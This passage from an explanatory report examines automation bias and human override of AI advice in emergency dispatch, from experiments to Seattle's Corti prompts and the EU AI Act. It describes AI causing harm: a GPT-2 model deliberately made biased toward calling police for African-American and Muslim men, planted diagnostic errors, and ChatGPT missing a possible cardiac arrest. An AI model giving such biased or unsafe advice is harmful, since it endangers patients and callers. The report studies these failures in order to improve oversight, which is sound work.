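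Sweden is a good place to measure the effect of automatic ambulance dispatch because SOS Alarm has been introducing it gradually since 2019. If the regions started at different times, researchers could compare changes in arrival times between those that had switched and those that hadn't. They should also count how often a dispatcher had to replace the vehicle after the alert had gone out, because the average arrival time could improve while a small number of patients waited much longer than before.

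## Experiments with wrong or biased advice

Dispatch records show when a dispatcher replaced a badly chosen ambulance, but when a dispatcher followed a wrong recommendation, they show only that the dispatcher agreed with it. To identify automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when other information shows it is wrong, researchers need to know that the advice was wrong, that the operator could have noticed, and that the operator would have done better alone. Live services seldom know all of this, and none would deliberately give dispatchers wrong advice during real emergency calls. The evidence therefore comes mostly from experiments, usually with doctors, pilots or students rather than dispatchers. Many participants followed bad advice, but it is much less certain how many dispatchers would do so during a call.

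### A fault on a child-welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a live service that accidentally gave its staff wrong advice. The service is a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate if the score for the risk of a child being taken into care was 18 or more. But a fault in the live database queries turned some inputs into zeros, so workers sometimes saw scores that were too low or too high.

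Workers investigated 66% of all reports that the software flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. It probably helped that they could still open the original records and had learned the job before the software was introduced. A dispatcher usually has no such records and depends on the caller for information.

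It is hard to say how much the mistaken flags misled workers. They investigated about 45% of reports overall, and most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, so many of the wrongly flagged reports would have led to an investigation anyway. This is the problem of baseline agreement again. Only a comparison group could solve it, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a randomised field trial of such errors would be unethical.

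### From checklists to recommended actions

Simulators avoid the ethical problem of giving wrong advice in real emergencies. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, tested how pilots responded to a simulated engine fire. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% complied although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error, so automation explains at most the difference of 50 percentage points.

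Jovchevski and colleagues also cite research showing that automation bias tends to increase when software recommends a specific action instead of only helping with analysis. Many dispatch systems recommend actions, such as sending a certain vehicle with its siren on. An experiment on mental-health emergencies tested whether rewording biased advice would make it less harmful.

### Medical help or the police

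For *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental-health emergency, and chose each time whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether each summary described the man as Caucasian or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

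One group of participants decided without advice. The others saw advice from either an unbiased or a biased version of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers created the biased version by training GPT-2 further on only 2,000 short sentences, after which it was much more likely to suggest the police for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants received prescriptive advice, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a descriptive flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag if the model favoured medical help.

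The table shows how the man's race or religion changed the odds that a participant would call the police. A value above 1 means participants were more likely to call the police for an African-American man than for a Caucasian man, or for a Muslim man than for a man whose religion was not mentioned in the summary.

| Advice | Clinicians, African-American | Clinicians, Muslim | Non-experts, African-American | Non-experts, Muslim |
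|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Prescriptive, unbiased model | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Prescriptive, biased model | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Descriptive, unbiased model | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Descriptive, biased model | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for prescriptive advice from the biased model were statistically significant. If a clinician would have called the police for a Caucasian man 30% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.54 means the clinician would have called about 40% of the time for an African-American man in the same situation. Clinicians were not obviously less influenced by the biased advice than non-experts. The non-expert results warrant a little more caution because the researchers had to remove 2,347 duplicate responses from that group, compared with 15 from the clinicians.

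Adam and colleagues conclude that descriptive flags let participants keep their original, unbiased judgement. The evidence for this is stronger for religion than for race. In a rough comparison, the effects of descriptive and prescriptive wording differed clearly for Muslim men, among both clinicians and non-experts, but the differences for African-American men could be due to chance. For clinicians who saw biased flags about African-American men, the 95% interval is 0.76 to 1.65, so the flags could have had as large an effect as the prescriptive advice.

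Flags also weakened the effect of good advice. Prescriptive advice from the unbiased model to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of calling them by 2.74, but a flag multiplied those odds by only 1.57. Among non-experts, the ratio fell from 2.87 to 1.18, which was no longer significant. Some of the protection must therefore come from people paying less attention to flags in general. In the joint-accuracy formula, flags may increase both the share of the software's errors that operators correct and the share of its right answers that they reject.

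The prescriptive and descriptive conditions also differed in how often participants saw a message. Prescriptive advice appeared on every call, but descriptive advice did not appear when the model favoured medical help. An experiment that displayed "low risk of violence" on those calls would show how much of the difference in results came from the wording.

Even so, the results are a good reason for the software to describe a risk and leave the response to the dispatcher when it makes uncertain judgements about a person, such as whether he is dangerous. The case is weaker for a well-tested cardiac arrest alert, where hesitation can be fatal. The wording also has to match the procedure. If a centre's rules require dispatchers to send the police whenever a violence flag appears, a flag that only describes the risk still works as an instruction.

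Overrides alone are unlikely to remove this kind of bias. A recommendation to send the police to one agitated man may look reasonable, and the dispatcher can't see that the software would have recommended medical help for a white man who behaved the same way. Detecting the bias requires comparing recommendations across many calls, or running the same call through the software with only the race or religion changed.

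### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

Newer experiments have planted medical errors in advice from large language models, text-generating programs such as ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, each with 20 hours of training in using such models and judging their output, diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

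Doctors whose advice contained planted errors made the correct first-choice diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for doctors whose advice contained none. Their scores for diagnostic reasoning were 73.3% and 84.9%, respectively. The first group's averages include three cases with sound advice. If they did as well as the other group on those cases, their first-choice diagnosis was correct only about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong, roughly 29 points below the other group.

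The trial attributes the gap to automation bias, but its design can't show how much of the gap that bias caused, because no group diagnosed the cases without advice. Some doctors in the group with sound advice may have reached the right diagnosis only because ChatGPT supplied it. If so, the other group, lacking that help, would have scored lower even if it had ignored every planted error. A third group without advice would have shown how much wrong advice hurt and how much good advice helped.

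The same caution applies to an even larger effect among radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. Good dispatch software would also build credibility before its first serious mistake, but over months rather than ten cases.

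A study of pathologists has a better baseline because each participant also worked alone. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first without help and, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. According to the first report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), 38 of the 560 estimates (about 7%) went from right to wrong after wrong advice, while 29 went from wrong to right with the AI's help. The experts' average error still fell, because it also counts improvements too small to make a wrong estimate right. Some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since people who judge the same image twice don't always give the same answer.

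### What helped doctors reject bad advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and each recommendation came with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings.

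Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the amount by which the planted errors seem to have lowered scores in the earlier trial, though the doctors and the version of ChatGPT were different. The traffic light was a second opinion from other models, so it should work best when they don't make the same mistakes as the first. Planted errors may be unusually easy for them to detect. The trial introduced both cues together, so its results can't show whether the general accuracy figure helped.

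The Swedish dispatchers who followed red and orange markers at almost the same rate had no such accuracy figures. A dispatch centre could test a display more like the one Qazi and colleagues used, but the ratings would have to appear within seconds and be accurate for emergency calls.

Explanations can help or do harm, depending on their form. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade-press account, step-by-step reasoning improved their performance most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. The list wasn't safer here even though it sounds less prescriptive than a single answer, which is a reason not to read too much into the police experiment.

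Doctors were much better at stopping dangerous advice in a simulated intensive care ward. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 38 doctors examined a mannequin, read the patient's chart and chose doses of two treatments before seeing advice that supposedly came from an AI. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior or second opinion.

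The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If each of those decisions had replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the doctors would have improved on the software only if it was right less than about 74% of the time. The real cutoff is higher, because a doctor's own dose could be just as safe. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and the researchers had told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the tool on live patients, so bad advice should have been easier than usual to reject.

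Eye tracking of half of the doctors showed that they looked at the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe, but did not look more at the patient's monitor, the chart or the software's explanations. They had probably noticed that the advice was far from the dose they had already chosen. A dispatch program could similarly have dispatchers enter their own urgency level before it displays its recommendation, much as the Danish Index does. This would add a few seconds to each call, which may be too long a delay for a suspected cardiac arrest.

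### An AI call-taker without a dispatcher

All these operators had some training and could reject the advice. *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response* (Grace, Son and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when software talks directly to the caller and no dispatcher can correct it. Twenty-five students and university staff without first-aid training entered a cubicle where a mannequin was bleeding heavily from the shoulder. ChatGPT-3, acting as an American 9-1-1 call-taker, gave them spoken instructions.

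Only five participants controlled the bleeding. ChatGPT's instructions varied between sessions. It told almost all participants to press on the wound, but told only 72% to keep pressing. It told about half to reposition the patient and told a fifth about a tourniquet, which can cause harm if used inappropriately. One participant reported a gunshot wound and answered "no" when asked whether the patient was conscious and breathing. That answer should have led to further questions about a possible cardiac arrest, but ChatGPT continued with instructions for the wound and later advised her to keep monitoring the patient's breathing.

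Participants who were failing didn't realize it. On a scale from 5 to 25, those who failed rated their trust in ChatGPT at 18.6 on average, and those who succeeded rated it at 18. Participants answered ChatGPT's questions, seldom asked their own and never told it what they needed. A service that judged an AI call-taker by caller satisfaction could therefore miss even frequent failures. The two groups had received broadly similar instructions, so much of the difference in outcome must have come from how well people carried them out. Like ChatGPT, a trained dispatcher couldn't have seen the wound, but would have known to check whether the caller was still pressing hard.

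The experiment had no group instructed by a human dispatcher and no group without instructions, so it does not show that ChatGPT did worse than a human dispatcher. The researchers ran the sessions in early 2024 with a general-purpose model that they had limited to fewer than 30 words per reply. Current models would probably give better instructions. Even then, an untrained caller is a poor safeguard against the remaining errors. Tests without human callers can't measure how well callers catch these errors. In *DispatchMAS*, for example, language models played both the caller and the dispatcher, and four doctors judged the simulated calls.

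### How far written cases resemble live calls

A written case gives the reader all the relevant facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks, not spoken advice during a consultation. Dispatchers interviewed for *Medical dispatchers' perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls* described the call as a dialogue that depends on how the caller sees and presents the problem. A fact that contradicts the software may emerge only if the dispatcher asks for it, so it may never come up if a recommendation appears early and the dispatcher stops asking questions. Automation bias could then be more common on calls than in written cases, and harder to find in the recording.

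Experiments also give participants much more time than dispatchers have. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and those in the simulated ward had about seven. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, Norwegian dispatchers said that high workload and a target of answering 90% of calls within ten seconds made them feel they had to keep calls short. They also had less opportunity to ask colleagues for advice, which many doctors in the simulated ward did when they were unsure. The median assessment lasted 55 seconds for stroke patients whom the Oslo centre had failed to identify.

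Time pressure may not always make people rely more on software. Rosbach and colleagues imposed a time limit on half of the images and found that wrong advice did not overturn right estimates more often, but the resulting errors were larger. In these cases, the weight experts gave to the AI's estimate rose from 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). Of two earlier studies they cite, one found more reliance under time pressure and the other found less.

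A caller's distress could also make a dispatcher more or less likely to override a recommendation. Calming the caller takes attention away from checking the screen, but fear in the caller's voice may convince the dispatcher that a low urgency rating is wrong. Simulated calls reproduce only some of this distress. *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR*, a study with university students as callers, acknowledges that real callers are often older, more upset or surrounded by distractions. Actors would still be much better than written summaries. The 2017 Swedish comparison of two protocols used actors, and researchers could repeat it with planted wrong recommendations and a group of dispatchers who received no advice.

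Evidence from real clinics is reassuring but indirect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A classification program could barely tell them apart, so the doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's text wholesale. But a few serious errors among hundreds of ordinary notes would hardly change this result, so the comparison can't rule out that some doctors adopted a wrong suggestion.

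Dispatchers also carry professional responsibility, which participants in an experiment do not. That responsibility might make them check more carefully, although telling people they are accountable may not be enough. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers experiments with students and commercial pilots, reports that participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that a stronger sense of responsibility would improve decisions.

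Feeling responsible also doesn't give a dispatcher time to check a recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias. If a dispatcher follows a wrong recommendation because three other calls are waiting, hiring another dispatcher will help much more than warning her about automation bias.

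## AI listening to medical calls in Seattle

Seattle's fire department says it also turned to software because of a shortage, in its case of ambulances and crews. Since December 2023, a program from Corti, the Danish company behind the Copenhagen alerts, has analysed the city's emergency medical calls as they happen and suggested which callers dispatchers should transfer to a nurse line. Most residents could only have learned of this in June 2026, when *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) described it in The Seattle Times. Officials responded that a dispatcher still makes every decision. That appears to be true, but they have released nothing to show whether dispatchers reject the suggestions they should.

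### What the program hears and suggests

Officials describe the recommendation as a message that pops up on the dispatcher's screen during a call and suggests transferring the caller to the nurse line. It doesn't suggest a diagnosis or further questions. The caller stays with the dispatcher unless the dispatcher makes the transfer. Assistant chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that the department doesn't penalise dispatchers who ignore the messages.

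The department also uses other Corti products, which makes the case easy to misdescribe. In a 2021 release carried by Business Wire, Corti announced software for writing and managing the protocols that Seattle's call takers follow. Its AI also checks whether dispatchers asked the right questions on completed calls. According to Corti's *Seattle Fire Dept Triaging Accuracy*, the department handles 149,000 medical calls a year and could previously review only 0.25% of them reliably, or about 370. Checking more calls is a sensible use of the technology, but it doesn't affect calls in progress.

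Corti's chief executive has written that AI has given Seattle's dispatchers real-time support since 2019. The department says it first used AI on live calls in December 2023, and only for the nurse line. He may have meant the protocol software. Either way, the Copenhagen evidence on cardiac arrest alerts is of little use in judging these prompts, because a false alert there could send an unneeded ambulance, while a false prompt in Seattle could delay a needed one.

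It is less clear what the program takes into account. The Copenhagen version used only words, but a 2019 agreement between Corti and the department described an application, then in development, that would listen for intonation and filter background noise. Fire chief Harold Scoggins told a city council committee in September 2026 that the program responds to a caller's words, pace and tone (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). His remark may not be technically precise, but if he was right, somebody should test whether a caller who stays calm while describing something serious is more likely to trigger a prompt.

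### The warning in 2019 and the dispute in 2026

The same year the agreement was signed, a city technology officer sent the fire department a memo warning about experimenting with AI on medical calls. She knew of research showing that such systems can reproduce racial and gender bias, and the memo also mentioned accents and disabilities, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). She recommended precautions, including a plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of a later Beekman story, says her recommendations apparently had almost no effect.

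Her worry was reasonable, since the Copenhagen program missed more arrests when callers had a heavy dialect or did not speak Danish. In Seattle, the harm would depend on which words the program got wrong. If it recognized none of the caller's words, it would probably show no prompt, and the caller would get the usual response. If it recognized "dizzy" and "since yesterday" but missed "chest", it could suggest the nurse line for a patient having a heart attack. A dispatcher might notice the mistake, but would be less likely to if they were also struggling with the caller's accent.

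In its defence, the department said in June 2026 that it had been cautious and that the dispatcher kept "ultimate authority". Corti said trained dispatchers made every decision under the department's own protocols, and that it could not use Seattle's calls to train programs for other customers. The critics Beekman interviewed objected that the city had not reviewed the program publicly or measured its results. Most did not oppose AI on emergency calls in principle. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said it wasn't clear whether the program was good or bad.

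Council members discussed the matter in September. Scoggins said the department used the nurse line because calls were increasing and it had a limited number of vehicles, and he confirmed that the dispatcher has the final say. He acknowledged, according to KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026), that the department doesn't track calls after the transfer. Officials told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the program. In November, after the 2019 memo became public, experts called on the city to suspend the program until a public evaluation was complete.

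### The nurse line's share of the problem

Some of the most serious complaints concern the nurse line, which opened in 2022, more than a year before the prompts began. Its nurses work in Texas for American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. They can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send the patient to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. When the line opened, the department exempted ambulances ordered by these nurses from the contract's time limits and stopped tracking how long they took.

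That year, 71-year-old Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher transferred her, although she called back several times. She was later found dead. Her estate sued, and the city and AMR denied the allegations, partly because it was unclear when she died and whether the delay caused her death. AMR settled the lawsuit in summer 2026.

The AI prompts had no part in this because they didn't exist yet. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists "at least one wrongful death lawsuit" among the consequences of the program, which is wrong if that lawsuit is the Hogan case.

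The two problems are still connected, because the harm from following a wrong prompt depends on what happens after the transfer. Beekman reports in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that some other cities kept time limits for ambulances ordered by nurses, or automatically raise the priority of delayed cases. Under such rules, a wrongly transferred patient could still get help reasonably soon. In Seattle, the nurse can catch a bad prompt that the dispatcher followed, but the ambulance the nurse then orders has no time limit.

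Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, called oversight of these ambulances the "main to-do item". He has a good case, since time limits would protect patients whether the mistake came from the software or a dispatcher. But AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to the change.

### More transfers, but better ones?

The main figure on the program's effect is a rise in transfers to the nurse line. In a 2024 Corti news release, Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, credited the prompts with a 50% increase, which the department later corrected to 32%.

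Such a rise doesn't show how often dispatchers follow the prompts. Suppose dispatchers used to transfer 100 callers a month and now transfer 132. The program might have flagged exactly those 132, in which case dispatchers followed every prompt, or it might have flagged 400, including those 132, in which case they rejected two-thirds of its suggestions. A simple before-and-after comparison also can't show how much of the rise the program caused, because the nurse line was still fairly new and dispatchers may have been getting used to it.

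Another result suggests that dispatchers do use their own judgement. According to Lombard, the prompts were meant to help dispatchers identify suitable calls more consistently. Sayre had hoped that dispatchers would start using the nurse line at similar rates, but in 2025 he told a symposium that they had not. If everyone had transferred all the flagged callers and no others, the rates should have converged, provided that the dispatchers were handling a similar mix of calls. Some must therefore have been rejecting prompts that colleagues would have accepted, or transferring callers whom the program hadn't flagged. It is unknown whether those dispatchers were more or less careful than their colleagues.

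Sayre nevertheless told the symposium that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on calls about sicker patients. That was premature, because in May 2026 the department still had no figures to share on whether the program improved outcomes, and a wrong transfer would be more dangerous for these patients.

### Which records exist

The city has only parts of the record it would need to judge the overrides.

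| Record | What is known |
|---|---|
| Prompts shown | The program produces them during calls, but the department has shared no count |
| Prompts rejected, and why | No figures shared; it is unclear whether anyone logs them |
| Transfers to the nurse line | The department counts them and reported the 32% rise |
| Waits for ambulances ordered by nurses | The city does not track them and leaves this to AMR |
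| Patients' outcomes | The city can link some dispatch records to medical records, but has shared no results for the prompts |

Seattle Innovation & Performance's *March 2026 Updates* (2026) describes software, built with the fire department and the University of Washington, that automatically links dispatch records with medical outcomes. If the city also had a log of the prompts, it could probably find out what was wrong with many of the patients whose dispatcher rejected a prompt, since an ambulance crew would usually have seen them. Patients whose dispatcher followed a prompt are harder to trace because, as Scoggins told the committee, once dispatchers have transferred these calls, "they are now out of our system".

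Even perfect records of the overrides would be of little use without data on the patients whose prompts dispatchers accepted. Suppose dispatchers reject 300 of 1,000 prompts, and crews find that 30 of those 300 patients needed urgent care. If only five of the other 700 patients did, dispatchers caught most of the program's dangerous mistakes, but if 70 did, they would have done just as well by rejecting prompts at random. The London study of raised calls had the same gap in its data.

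The University of Washington's evaluation will therefore need AMR's records as well as the city's. It would also help to know which callers the dispatchers would have transferred without the program's suggestions. For a random share of calls, the program could record its suggestions without showing them, as Corti's software did in Copenhagen.

It could even hide the prompts on every call, which would end them, as the critics want, while still collecting data. Ambulance services could probably handle the extra work. When the nurse line opened, Global Medical Response's *AMR and Seattle Fire Announce New Emergency Healthcare Program* gave an estimate of 8,000 to 10,000 transfers a year. If there are now 10,000, and the prompts caused the whole 32% rise, hiding them would return about 2,400 callers a year to the usual process, or six or seven a day. Most transferred callers go to hospital by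 ambulance anyway, so there might be about three extra journeys a day. Hiding the prompts wouldn't satisfy anyone who objects to the program analysing calls at all.

### What callers were told

Callers are not told that software is analysing their call, and Beekman found no notice on the Seattle Fire Department's website. The department's *2023 annual report* does mention, in one line, "an AI component to our dispatch system" that would route calls more quickly. A resident who read that line would probably not have guessed that the program listened to patients and suggested sending some of them to a nurse in Texas.

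In August 2026 the department began testing another Corti product, which transcribes conversations between crews and patients. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) says that crews tell patients about the software before starting it, as far as the patient's condition allows, and leave it off if the patient objects. Crews also correct the transcript before they copy anything into the medical record. The program that listens to calls, which can affect whether an ambulance comes, has no published assessment or procedure for refusing it.

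Asking for consent during an emergency call would be a mistake because it would delay every call, including those about cardiac arrest. A clear public notice would avoid that delay. It would also make overrides slightly more likely to work, because a caller who knew that software might have suggested the nurse line could ask the dispatcher to reconsider. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues that someone wrongly sent out of the emergency system has a right to know how it happened. The city would need to record the software's prompt to be able to tell them.

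A Seattle ordinance requires a review of technology that observes or analyses people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice, and it might have led to an earlier review of Corti's program. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022) examined the department's ordinary dispatch software under this ordinance. That software recommends which type of vehicle to send, based on the reported problem and location. The city has not assessed Corti's program in the same way, although analysing what callers say seems at least as intrusive.

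The city's newer AI policy requires employees to carry out a racial equity review before using AI in a new way, The Urbanist reports. The city's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program* adds that employees must buy AI through approved channels that account for its particular risks. It is unclear whether these rules apply to the existing prompts, but extending the prompts to sicker patients, as Sayre proposed, should count as a new use.

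### What other American call centres want from AI

Many centres are considering AI, but Seattle's use of it is unusual. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports the views of 740 people who work in emergency communications and finds that 42% of centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes centres that are only thinking about it, so the share using it on live emergency calls could be far smaller. Respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcribing calls, answering non-emergency lines and translating, and they broadly agreed that it would never replace people. The tasks listed don't include advising dispatchers on who can do without an immediate ambulance.

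Snohomish County, north of Seattle, uses AI to answer its non-emergency line. During a storm, the program texted utility information to 400 callers and transferred 149 calls to human dispatchers as possible emergencies, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. One of the transferred calls came from a woman whose husband had a health condition and was stuck on a chair lift between floors. When the program wrongly flags a call, a dispatcher spends a minute on someone who didn't need one. Its dangerous mistakes are the emergencies it misses, which dispatchers can't override because those calls never reach them.

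Translation can create a similar problem, even though the respondents considered it routine. If a program mistranslates "he can't breathe" as "he can't sleep", a dispatcher who doesn't speak the caller's language may have no reason to doubt it, and every later recommendation will be based on that error.

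## The European Union's legal duty to allow override

Seattle's department chose to give its dispatchers the final say, but European Union law will require this for most AI that advises dispatchers. Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act, requires makers to let people override such software and ambulance services to assign people with the training and authority to do so. Neither duty applies yet. The Act is much more specific about giving people the power to override than about checking whether they use it well.

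### Why dispatch software is high-risk

The Act allows high-risk AI under certain conditions. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 5(d), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services, deciding which dispatch comes first, and triaging emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that these uses are included because badly developed or wrongly used software can endanger life, health and property in critical situations.

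Under the draft guidelines, a maker can't avoid the high-risk label by having a person approve each recommendation. One of the Commission's examples, which closely resembles the Copenhagen alert, is software that transcribes a call live, compares it with earlier calls and helps the call taker recognise a life-threatening emergency. Software that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk, provided that it doesn't classify the call. That boundary will be hard to enforce, because a program that highlights "not breathing" already does much of what an alert does.

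The European Commission's *Article 6* contains four exceptions for listed systems that don't materially influence decisions. They cover software that

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of a completed human activity;
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case;
- prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

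Few dispatch tools will qualify. The European Commission treats a score or ranking as more than a procedural task, and a specific recommendation about a case as more than preparation. A program like the Swedish one, which ranks waiting patients, also does more than improve on the nurses' finished assessments, because an improvement in this sense must not change the position of the people affected, and a ranking changes who waits longest.

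Article 6 also makes any listed system high-risk if it profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as health. A program that predicts how sick a patient is from age, sex and symptoms appears to do that. If so, none of the four exceptions could exempt it from high-risk status.

### Scripts without a learned model

A scripted protocol also recommends an urgency level, but it probably falls outside the Act. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* note that not all automated decision-making counts as AI. The legal definition, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 6 Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*, requires a system to infer from its input how to generate an output. Recital 12 of the Act excludes programs that only execute rules written entirely by people. A decision tree of any size fits that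 description if people wrote every question and assigned every code.

Software can count as AI without having learned from data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation among the types of AI. A program that searches for the best way to assign ten ambulances to three patients might therefore be covered, while a simple rule to send the nearest ambulance probably isn't.

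So the Act can treat two programs differently even if they give a dispatcher the same wrong advice. A European centre could probably keep the Medical Priority Dispatch System's restriction on lowering a level as long as a script set the level. If a learned model set it, somebody would probably need the power to raise or lower it.

### What the maker has to build

The maker, called the provider in the Act, must design high-risk software so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the buyer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

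They must be able to understand what the software can and can't do, and to notice when it malfunctions. For the Copenhagen alert, this would have meant telling dispatchers how often it was wrong and for which callers it missed more arrests. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A red marker that means "high confidence" but could easily be read as "very sick" would be hard to defend.

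The software must also help dispatchers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its recommendations. Article 14 does not mention under-reliance, so a service could satisfy this clause by warning only about over-reliance, even though overrides in the Swedish ranking trial probably did more harm than good. The duty to explain the software's capacities partly makes up for this omission, because dispatchers who know how often the software is right have a reason to follow it.

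The law requires that the people assigned to oversee the software be able, in any situation, to decide not to use it or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The software doesn't have to wait for an operator's consent before acting. Under Sweden's automatic assignment, a dispatcher who can recall the crew can arguably reverse the output, though the lost minutes can't be recovered. Only those assigned to oversight need the power to override, so a centre could reserve it for nurses, as England does for clinicians, if a nurse is always available.

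Finally, they must be able to bring the software to a halt "in a safe state". People keep calling an emergency line after the software stops, so a safe stop requires a current list of patients and vehicles that staff can work from by hand. London's staff lacked such a list when their system failed in 1992.

### What the ambulance service has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation using the software. An ambulance service can't meet these duties just by buying a compliant product.

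| Subject | Maker | Ambulance service |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Makes them understandable | Follows the instructions and monitors the software |
| Automation bias | Enables staff to remain aware of it | Assigns competent, trained staff and supports them |
| Override | Builds the function | Gives the people in charge authority to use it |
| Stopping | Provides a safe way to halt | Suspends use if it has reason to suspect a relevant risk |
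| Records | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

A service that develops its own software takes on both sets of duties. Every service must also tell workers and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk system at work, and must report serious incidents to the maker and the authorities. A public authority may not use a system that is missing from the EU's database of high-risk AI.

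The service must also inform patients if high-risk software helps to make decisions about them, whereas Seattle's callers hear nothing about the program analysing their calls. Article 26 doesn't specify when or how to inform patients, so it is unclear whether a public notice would be enough.

Article 12 requires software that can record events automatically, and Article 26 requires the service to keep those records. The records are of limited use for studying overrides because they may not include the dispatcher's reason for an override or the patient's eventual diagnosis.

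### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published the amending regulation, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

A separate rule, which takes effect on 2 August 2028, classifies software as high-risk if it is a medical device and needs an outside assessment before sale. Zicari and colleagues thought the Copenhagen tool was very likely a medical device. It isn't clear which date applies to a dispatch tool that falls under both rules, so a cautious service would prepare for the earlier one.

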